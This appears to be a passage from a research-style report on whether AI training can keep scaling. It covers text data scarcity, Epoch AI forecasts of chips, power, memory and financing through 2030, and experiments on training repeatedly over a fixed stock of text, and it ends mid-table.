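The stock estimate counts every public page as available, yet many publishers now try to keep AI companies out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. In one year, sites used robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to close off about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset. The share was at least 28 percent among C4's most actively maintained sources. Including restrictions in terms of service raises the figure for C4 as a whole to 45 percent. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

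If developers lost 45 percent of the stock of public text, they would run out only about ten months sooner. That may understate the harm, because the sites that block crawlers tend to be well maintained. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and new restrictions don't remove pages from archives that developers have already downloaded. Blocking therefore threatens the supply of new, high-quality text more than the total supply.

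Developers can also pay for text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit has roughly 600 billion tokens of public text. At the same price per token, 100 trillion tokens would cost $10 billion a year. Most web text is surely worth less than Reddit's, but it is no longer safe to assume that the whole stock is free.

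Private text is more plentiful than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly a quadrillion tokens and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Their messaging figure is probably too low, because they counted 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7. They suggest 625 trillion tokens for email. Educating Silicon estimates 1,200 trillion for email and 650 trillion for stored messages. These estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

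Using all of the text on closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and developers are unlikely to get that much text. People wrote these messages without expecting anyone to train on them, so using them would seriously breach their privacy and invite lawsuits. The text is also scattered among competing companies, and much of it is probably low-quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged the supply of public images and video too small to change the date much.

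### What happens after the text runs out

An estimate of the stock of public text gives a date when it would run out, but not how much progress would slow or when the slowdown would start. It treats every usable token as equally valuable, but developers presumably use the best ones first, so returns could fall well before the text runs out. It also doesn't show shortages of particular kinds of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as already scarce.

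The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of the slowdown. With the text fixed, a network that grows without limit approaches a loss of

E + B/D^β

To see how much improvement this leaves, start from a compute-optimal model, where α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The part of the loss above E is then

A/N^α + B/D^β = ((α + β)/α) · B/D^β

Unlimited growth in the network removes everything but B/D^β, so it can shrink the reducible loss by at most a factor of (α + β)/α. In balanced training, where text grows too, reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). The increase in compute that would bring the same improvement is therefore

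k = ((α + β)/α)^((α + β)/(αβ))

k is about 50 with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, and about 56 with the corrected exponents. Both values are roughly consistent with the limit of about 100 that Villalobos and colleagues read off their own curve. D does not appear in the formula, so the ceiling is equally far away whether the stock is 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion, and a larger stock only delays when developers start to approach it.

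Most of the gain comes early. The table uses the corrected constants and assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and that all of the growth goes into a bigger network.

| Increase in compute, text fixed | Time needed | Equivalent increase in balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.7 years | 6x |
| 100x | 3.3 years | 19x |
| 1,000x | 5 years | 34x |
| Unlimited | – | 56x |

Progress would run at about 80 percent of its old pace for the first 1.7 years, about 47 percent for the next 1.7 years, and 25 percent after that. Villalobos and colleagues likewise expected three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau. The real gains could well be smaller, since the scaling law does not account for overfitting.

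Because such large networks are expensive to run, a developer might stop well short of the ceiling and use the compute to get more from the text instead.

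## Forecasts of chips, memory, power and money

Training bigger networks on the same text takes more compute, and compute takes chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Six years of such growth would take the largest run from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^29. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and four times that of the run that Villalobos and colleagues forecast would exhaust the public text. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

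### From chips and gigawatts to FLOP

For each possible limit, the researchers estimated a physical quantity in 2030 and the share of it that one developer could get. They then converted that share into training compute. For chips, the conversion is

C = n × s × u × T

where n is the number of chips, s is the peak number of operations each chip performs per second, u is the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that saves time and energy. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 million of them would perform 2 × 10^29 operations in six months.

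An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres together drew an average of just over 20 GW in 2024.

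The central estimate, which is very uncertain, was that a developer could get 8 GW for a single run, spread over several regions. US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, and other uses would take about 60 GW of that. The company with the largest share of the remaining 30 GW might hold a third of it and use 80 percent of that share for the run.

The researchers expected silicon wafers for chips to be plentiful. The two million H100s projected for 2024 would take up only about 5 percent of the suitable production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the memory itself. The researchers assumed that production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Their median forecast was that 100 million H100-equivalents could go to training in 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

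The ranges below are 80 percent intervals.

| Limit | Quantity estimated | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer and batch | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

At the low end of the range for power drawn from several regions, the largest training run would be a tenth of the size the trend predicts. At fourfold annual growth, that is a delay of about 20 months.

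### Why training can't be sped up without limit

Latency is the delay before a result is ready, however many chips are working on it. A network's layers must process a passage of text one after another, first in order and then, in the backward pass, in reverse. More chips can process more text at once in a larger batch, but the training algorithm adjusts the parameters only once per batch, and beyond a certain batch size, extra text barely improves each adjustment. Training on a large dataset therefore takes many batches, processed one after another.

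The shortest possible training time is

T = t × L × D/B

where t is the minimum time per layer for one batch, L is the number of layers, D is again the number of training tokens, and B is the number of tokens in a batch. Each layer needs eight large matrix multiplications per batch, counting both passes. On the hardware of 2024, each took at least 13.7 microseconds, most of it spent passing results between chips, so t was about 110 microseconds.

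Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. The largest model that could then be trained in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters in about 900 layers. Training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP and 14 quadrillion tokens, split into about 230 million batches that take roughly a tenth of a second each. Chips in a cluster that large would also have to exchange results between servers, which raises t to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The range in the table allows for the possibility that larger models can use larger batches.

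Even the bottom of that range is 15 times the size of the 2030 run, so if training runs kept growing fourfold a year, latency would become a limit about two years later. Engineers could postpone this limit further with servers that hold more chips, more direct connections between them, or networks with fewer layers. Training across distant sites adds little delay. Synchronising data centres around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would take about 0.11 seconds per batch, which would still permit a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP in 300 days.

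### How the forecast has held up

The chip forecast has been accurate so far. The study forecast that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and assumed that new chips would get 44 percent faster each year. Together, these imply that newly added computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release.

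*AI in 2030* extends the same trends and projects a training run 1,000 times larger than the largest at the time of writing, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. In the report, Epoch AI expects the total stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year while the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold. Runs can grow faster than the stock for a while because a frontier run used only about 2.5 percent of it. But at those rates, a single run would need a quarter of the stock within three to four years, and the growth of the largest runs would then have to slow towards that of the stock.

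Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) jointly estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW of power. To forecast the growth in power, they divided the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power has to grow 2.8-fold. They forecast growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, starting from a little over 100 MW. They estimated demand and did not model in detail whether suppliers could meet it.

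In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, but the true rate could be from 2.3- to 5.1-fold because there are only ten data points and each is an estimate that may be wrong. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July. By the formula above, Colossus 2 could then perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in six months, 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

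The researchers expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027, after which growth should return to the trend. Colossus 2 was still the largest site in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, compared with about 5.3 million on the fitted trend. Growth would have recovered by then, but the largest site would still be about four months behind the trend. A gap that small could be noise. If growth continued from there at the measured rate, the largest site would reach the 16 million H100-equivalents needed for the 2030 run in spring 2029. At the slowest plausible rate, it would do so in autumn 2029. That supports the 2024 forecast, provided the owner is willing to use a whole site for a single training run.

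### The memory shortage of 2026

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. The stacks are made of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that phones and laptops use, so HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that much of the growth in HBM came from converting ordinary DRAM production. By September 2026, demand for HBM was causing memory shortages across many industries, according to *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026).

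Memory manufacturers expect the shortage to last for years. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a South Korean company and leading HBM supplier, predicts that 2027 will be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company said the shortage would continue until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026, but its forecast runs only through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies are investing more in factories, but increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can open (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Buyers who need memory sooner have few options, because suppliers had reportedly allocated much of their 2027 capacity by August (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold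 out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers believe them. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and customers who fear a long shortage are more likely to sign. However, Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that a rally in memory shares stalled as some investors wondered whether record spending on data centres would end in oversupply.

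There is no clear public evidence that the memory shortage has delayed a training run. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also use HBM, and the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. SK Hynix took in a record $78.3 billion in one quarter. The shortage seems to affect AI companies mainly through higher prices, while makers of other electronics seem to have more trouble getting memory at all. But developers rarely announce postponed runs, and computing capacity might have grown faster than 2.5-fold a year if memory had been plentiful.

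### Grid connections and construction

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that paying for new gas power stations with carbon capture would add only about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs. The figure would rise to about 40 percent by 2030 because the price of computing is falling faster than its energy use, so each dollar's worth of chips needs more power.

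Time is the bigger problem. In 2024 a new American power project waited about five years on average for a grid connection. A transmission line took about ten years to build, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. But gas and solar plants can be built in less than two years, and the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. The researchers thought that even an extra 100 GW was possible if suppliers had three to five years to plan.

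Companies can build data centres faster than the grid can expand. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale site can take two years or less to build. That figure, based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, is measured from the start of construction, so it excludes any earlier wait for power. Land that already has a large grid connection is therefore valuable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is getting capacity from five sites with several developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says this is faster than waiting for one company to develop them all.

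A developer can also split a training run between sites, so no single local grid has to power all of it. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Linking whole campuses into one training cluster was still uncommon in mid-2026.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers divide their chips among training new models, running experiments and serving users (inference). The joint work with EPRI found that AI's power use was split roughly equally among the three. The 2024 study had assumed that 80 percent would go to training, on the grounds that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it did. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a developer spends four units training its next model for every unit it spends serving last year's.

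If only a third went to training, the 8 GW in the 2024 forecast would shrink to 3.3 GW. That would support a run of about 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP, about five months behind the trend. But Epoch AI now considers more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States plausible by 2030, up from 30 GW, and a third of the largest company's share of that would be about 5.5 GW. A developer can also use most of a new cluster for one large run before turning it over to users.

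In 2026, the shortage affected paying customers first. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because demand had exceeded its server capacity. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They risk turning people away if they buy too little and losing money on idle chips if they buy too much.

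Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure this gap worldwide. It calculated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40 percent of global AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. The result depends heavily on how much text users send with each request.

| Input per request | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
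| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

To generate each token, chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. A longer conversation means a larger record and more arithmetic, so each chip can serve fewer users. This matters most for coding agents, which work through long files over many steps.

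The researchers estimated potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, mostly by assuming that programmers worldwide would use AI as much as heavy users do. Demand seemed to be growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply in about five months under the high estimate with 25,000-token requests, or in about four years under the low estimate with 8,000-token requests. With 128,000-token requests, the high estimate is already eight times what the chips could supply.

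The tenfold figure counts tokens from models of every size, so it may overstate the growth in demand for large ones. Supply has also grown faster than computing power alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Its new measure of capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models.

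When capacity is short, experiments may be the easiest use for developers to cut, because serving users brings in revenue and a company that delays its next model could lose its lead. Cutting experiments could also free up a lot of chips. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs, which probably means it went to experiments and other research. But running fewer experiments could slow the efficiency gains that later models depend on.

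### Who pays for the next cluster

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1 GW site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, one of the largest in existence, cost about $35 billion. At these rates, a 6 GW cluster would cost roughly $190 billion to $300 billion, and a 16 GW cluster, the top of the EPRI range, would cost roughly $510 billion to $800 billion.

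Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

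Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a compute expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs and $15.2 billion for data centres. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

However, these loans depended heavily on guarantees from suppliers. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Broadcom and Google profit from the construction, so if several AI companies got into trouble together, the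 guarantors could face large losses just as their own sales were falling.

The Information argues, in connection with a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, that capital rather than compute has become the main bottleneck. These cloud companies, which rent out AI chips, are in a different financial position from Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Some cloud companies could be short of money while the leading developers can still raise plenty.

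For a few years, the leading developers can also grow by taking a larger share of existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would then rise from 20 percent to 40 percent in about two and a half years, and to about 80 percent within five. Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

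Once that room is gone, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. If investment stayed level, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, but more slowly.

The 2024 study estimated what developers could build if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not assess whether they would. That depends on the revenue investors expect, and their expectations can change much faster than a factory or power line can be built. If investors lost confidence, training runs could stop growing while chips and power were still available.

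## Experiments that train repeatedly on a fixed stock of text

A developer with spare chips but no new text can train on the old text again. Before 2023, most large language models were trained on only one pass through their data, and some researchers advised against reusing any of it. Experiments since then have measured how much each additional pass helps. The benefit depends heavily on the training recipe, and the usual recipe works poorly on repeated text.

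### What a repeated token is worth

The standard reference is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023. The researchers trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4. In one set of runs, they fixed the model's size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. They trained their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, on 178 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher after four epochs over 44 billion tokens than after one epoch over 178 billion distinct tokens. With 44 epochs over 4 billion tokens, the loss began to rise partway through training. Models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did runs on a noisier web dataset.

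The researchers summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. Each repetition adds less than the one before, and the constant R* sets how quickly the value fades. The fit gave R* of about 15. Four epochs are therefore worth

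1 + 15(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7

passes over fresh text. Forty epochs are worth about 15, and endless repetition is worth only 16. By this formula, the fivefold gain that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for takes between five and six epochs, while the fifteenfold gain they ruled out as wasteful takes about 42.

Training many times on the same text can still be worthwhile if compute is cheap enough. With 100 million distinct tokens, a compute-optimal single pass reached a loss of 8.10. The best model in the study reached 3.72 on the same text, but used about 7,000 times as much compute. Adding code also helped stretch the supply of text. Replacing up to half of the text with Python did not hurt a 4.2-billion-parameter model's scores on 19 language tasks.

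The formula can't predict a rise in loss, because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which the loss rose when they fitted the formula, because a developer can always stop training early or use a smaller model. They also suspected that the rise came from too little regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

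*Pre-training under infinite compute* supports that suspicion. Researchers at Stanford asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. Under the standard recipe, models overfitted. As the researchers added epochs, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

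The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a kind of regularization that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Once the researchers had tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each size, loss fell smoothly as the models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

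N is in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.43 for an infinitely large model and a value within 0.04 of that for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. A single model of modest size can therefore learn nearly everything this recipe can extract from the text.

An ensemble can learn more than a single model from the same text. The researchers trained several models separately, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. With infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, the ensemble would reach a loss of 3.34, and three were enough to beat 3.43. In the researchers' explanation, text usually offers several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on some of them, while separately trained models rely on different ones. Ensembles did better when each model had overfitted slightly more than was best for a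 model on its own.

| Recipe | Lowest estimated loss on 200 million tokens | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (3.27 with retuned members) | – |
| Ensemble of very large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

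The figure of 5.17 is for a hypothetical ensemble of infinitely many models, each infinitely large. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of that compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and original text. This model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

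Distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the ensemble. One compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens would use a model of 10 million parameters and about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for 16 epochs each takes about 11,000 times as much compute. No frontier developer will have that much compute relative to its text, so the smaller gain from weight decay alone is more relevant to the largest training runs.

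### Laws that include overfitting

A developer with a limited budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more epochs. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs to find out which is better. They reject the 2023 formula because it can't represent rising loss and doesn't properly account for larger models overfitting sooner. When they refitted it to their own data, it explained only 58 percent of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text.

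Their law counts each repeated token at full value but adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to the distinct text. The law explained 95 percent of the same variation with P as its only new constant. A version with four new constants explained 99 percent. In that version, doubling the repetitions roughly triples the penalty.

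The fitted constants for the simpler version give these losses for a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens:

| Epochs | Predicted loss, usual weight decay (0.1) | Predicted loss, strong weight decay (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 6 | 3.66 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| 12 | 3.78 | 3.41 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 3.42 |

With the usual weight decay, the loss is lowest at about six epochs. Strong weight decay cuts P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007, and moves the lowest loss to about 12 epochs. But when text is plentiful and the model is compute-optimal, strong weight decay gives a higher loss for the same compute. With 250 million distinct tokens, it starts to give a lower loss than the usual weight decay at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 170 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass.

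For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law predicts the lowest loss with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new law from Lovelace and colleagues predicts it with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both models, and the larger one reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the smaller. The configuration chosen with the new law also had the lower loss in two similar comparisons, though in one by only 0.01.

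They traced the disagreement to the constants in the base of the 2023 formula, which were fitted to DeepMind's training runs. Those constants explained 71 percent of the variation in the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those single-epoch runs explained 99 percent. Using the refitted constants in the old formula also shifted its recommended allocation toward larger models and fewer epochs.

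However, Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice directly, with 25 billion distinct tokens and more than 300 times the compute of any of these comparisons. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for 7.1 epochs, reached 2.376. The smaller model did better in this test, which is the largest direct one so far, though the gap is small and may be partly noise.

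Bryant and Liu propose a different law, whose overfitting term depends on the model's size and the amount of distinct text but not on the number of epochs, because they record the lowest loss reached at any point in training. The law implies that any fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. It also implies that training should use fewer distinct tokens and more epochs as data gets more expensive. When they refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs, it predicted the held-out runs better than the earlier laws did.

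The best model size in Bryant and Liu's law depends on the training recipe as well as the text, and better regularization can raise it. Bryant and Liu fit each law to a single recipe, while the Stanford team retuned weight decay for every model size and found that loss kept falling as models grew. This difference in method can account for the apparent contradiction between the two results.

These laws all predict loss, and loss may exaggerate the harm from overfitting. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on new text eventually rose, yet the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests kept widening. The model had probably become overconfident about some passages, and confident mistakes raise the average loss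 sharply without changing which answer the model rates most probable. Developers who stop training at the lowest loss may therefore stop too soon.

### Diffusion models

That study mainly examined masked diffusion models, which predict text differently from ordinary next-token (autoregressive) models. A masked diffusion model is given a passage with a random share of its tokens hidden and predicts them from the text on both sides. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the same passage provides a new prediction task every time. Developers can get similar variety by rewriting the text, but masked diffusion provides it without rewriting.

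Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, at 50 epochs. The diffusion models reached 3.55 at 500 epochs and were still improving. In the effective-data formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models. At those values, 100 epochs on the same text help a diffusion model as much as 91 epochs' worth of new text, and an autoregressive model as much as about 31.

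Ni and colleagues found a similar advantage with more text. A diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens matched an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each type, both with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of code, mostly Python. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding benchmarks. Diffusion models do overfit eventually, but much later than autoregressive models.

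The drawback of diffusion models is that they use more compute, both to train and to generate text. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach its best performance. If it uses one step per token, a diffusion model also needs 16 to 4,700 times as many operations to generate text, although chips can do many of them in parallel.

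Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the training compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones. This threshold grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 10 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives about 10^24 FLOP. The diffusion model in the code experiment had already pulled ahead by 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the formula's estimate may be too high, although that experiment measured benchmark scores and the formula predicts loss. For 100 trillion tokens, roughly the stock of distinct public text, the formula gives 5 × 10^32 FLOP, about 2,600 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The extrapolation covers six orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it gives little reason to expect diffusion to overcome the data bottleneck in frontier pretraining this decade.

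Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion itself explains the advantage. Both comparisons used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which lets autoregressive models overfit badly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million distinct tokens. At the usual setting, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. A diffusion model's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the second gap doesn't show that diffusion is worse. The two kinds of model also performed about equally at two other sizes.

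*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It attributes most of diffusion's advantage to randomly dropping tokens during training, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion when trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In earlier experiments by Ni and colleagues, dropout and hidden input tokens helped autoregressive models but didn't close the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also found no benefit from similar changes, and came close to diffusion only when they trained an autoregressive model to read each passage in 16 different orders. But neither group combined its changes with strong weight decay.

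On this evidence, better regularization probably accounts for most of the reported gap, though hiding tokens may still provide some additional benefit. When Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the original text and a partly hidden copy, the loss improved at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even with strong weight decay. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method requires more training compute, but the finished model needs no more compute to generate text than before, so it is more practical than diffusion for most developers.

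### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments with repeated text are tiny compared with the training runs of current models. The largest runs by Muennighoff and colleagues used 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 54,000 times as much. The Stanford team's largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20,000 times as many. Some results have at least held across a range of these smaller scales.

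| Result | Distinct tokens in the tests | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Four epochs are almost as good as fresh text | 14 to 44 billion | 8.7 billion parameters |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles reduce the text needed about fivefold | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Diffusion beats autoregressive models at the usual weight decay | 25 million to 10 billion | 8 billion |
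| Strong weight decay removes most of that advantage | 100 million | 664 million |

The result for four epochs has the best support. Galactica, a 2022 science model with 120 billion parameters, also improved throughout four epochs over 106 billion tokens. Its developers stopped training early in the fifth epoch because the loss had risen slightly, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar small rises at the start of an epoch that soon disappeared. Nobody trained a version of Galactica on fresh text for comparison, so the experiment shows that repetition helped but not how much better the model would have been with new text.

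The Stanford team found gains of about the same size at all four of its dataset sizes. Its fitted curves predict that the gains will persist with more text, although the four sizes cover only an eightfold range.

A frontier developer would also face a milder shortage than most of these experiments create. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI projected for 2030, would use about 67 times the compute needed for one compute-optimal pass over 100 trillion distinct tokens. Dividing the extra compute evenly between model size and repetition would give a model about eight times larger, with 40 trillion parameters, trained for eight epochs. By the 2023 formula, those eight epochs would be worth as much as 6.6 passes over fresh text.

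The overfitting penalty makes the outcome much less certain. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the bigger model and extra epochs would together lower the loss by about 0.018 if repeated text were as good as fresh text. The penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' simpler law would be P × 7 × 0.4, since training repeats the text seven times and the model has 0.4 parameters per distinct token.

| Source of P | P | Penalty | Net change in loss |
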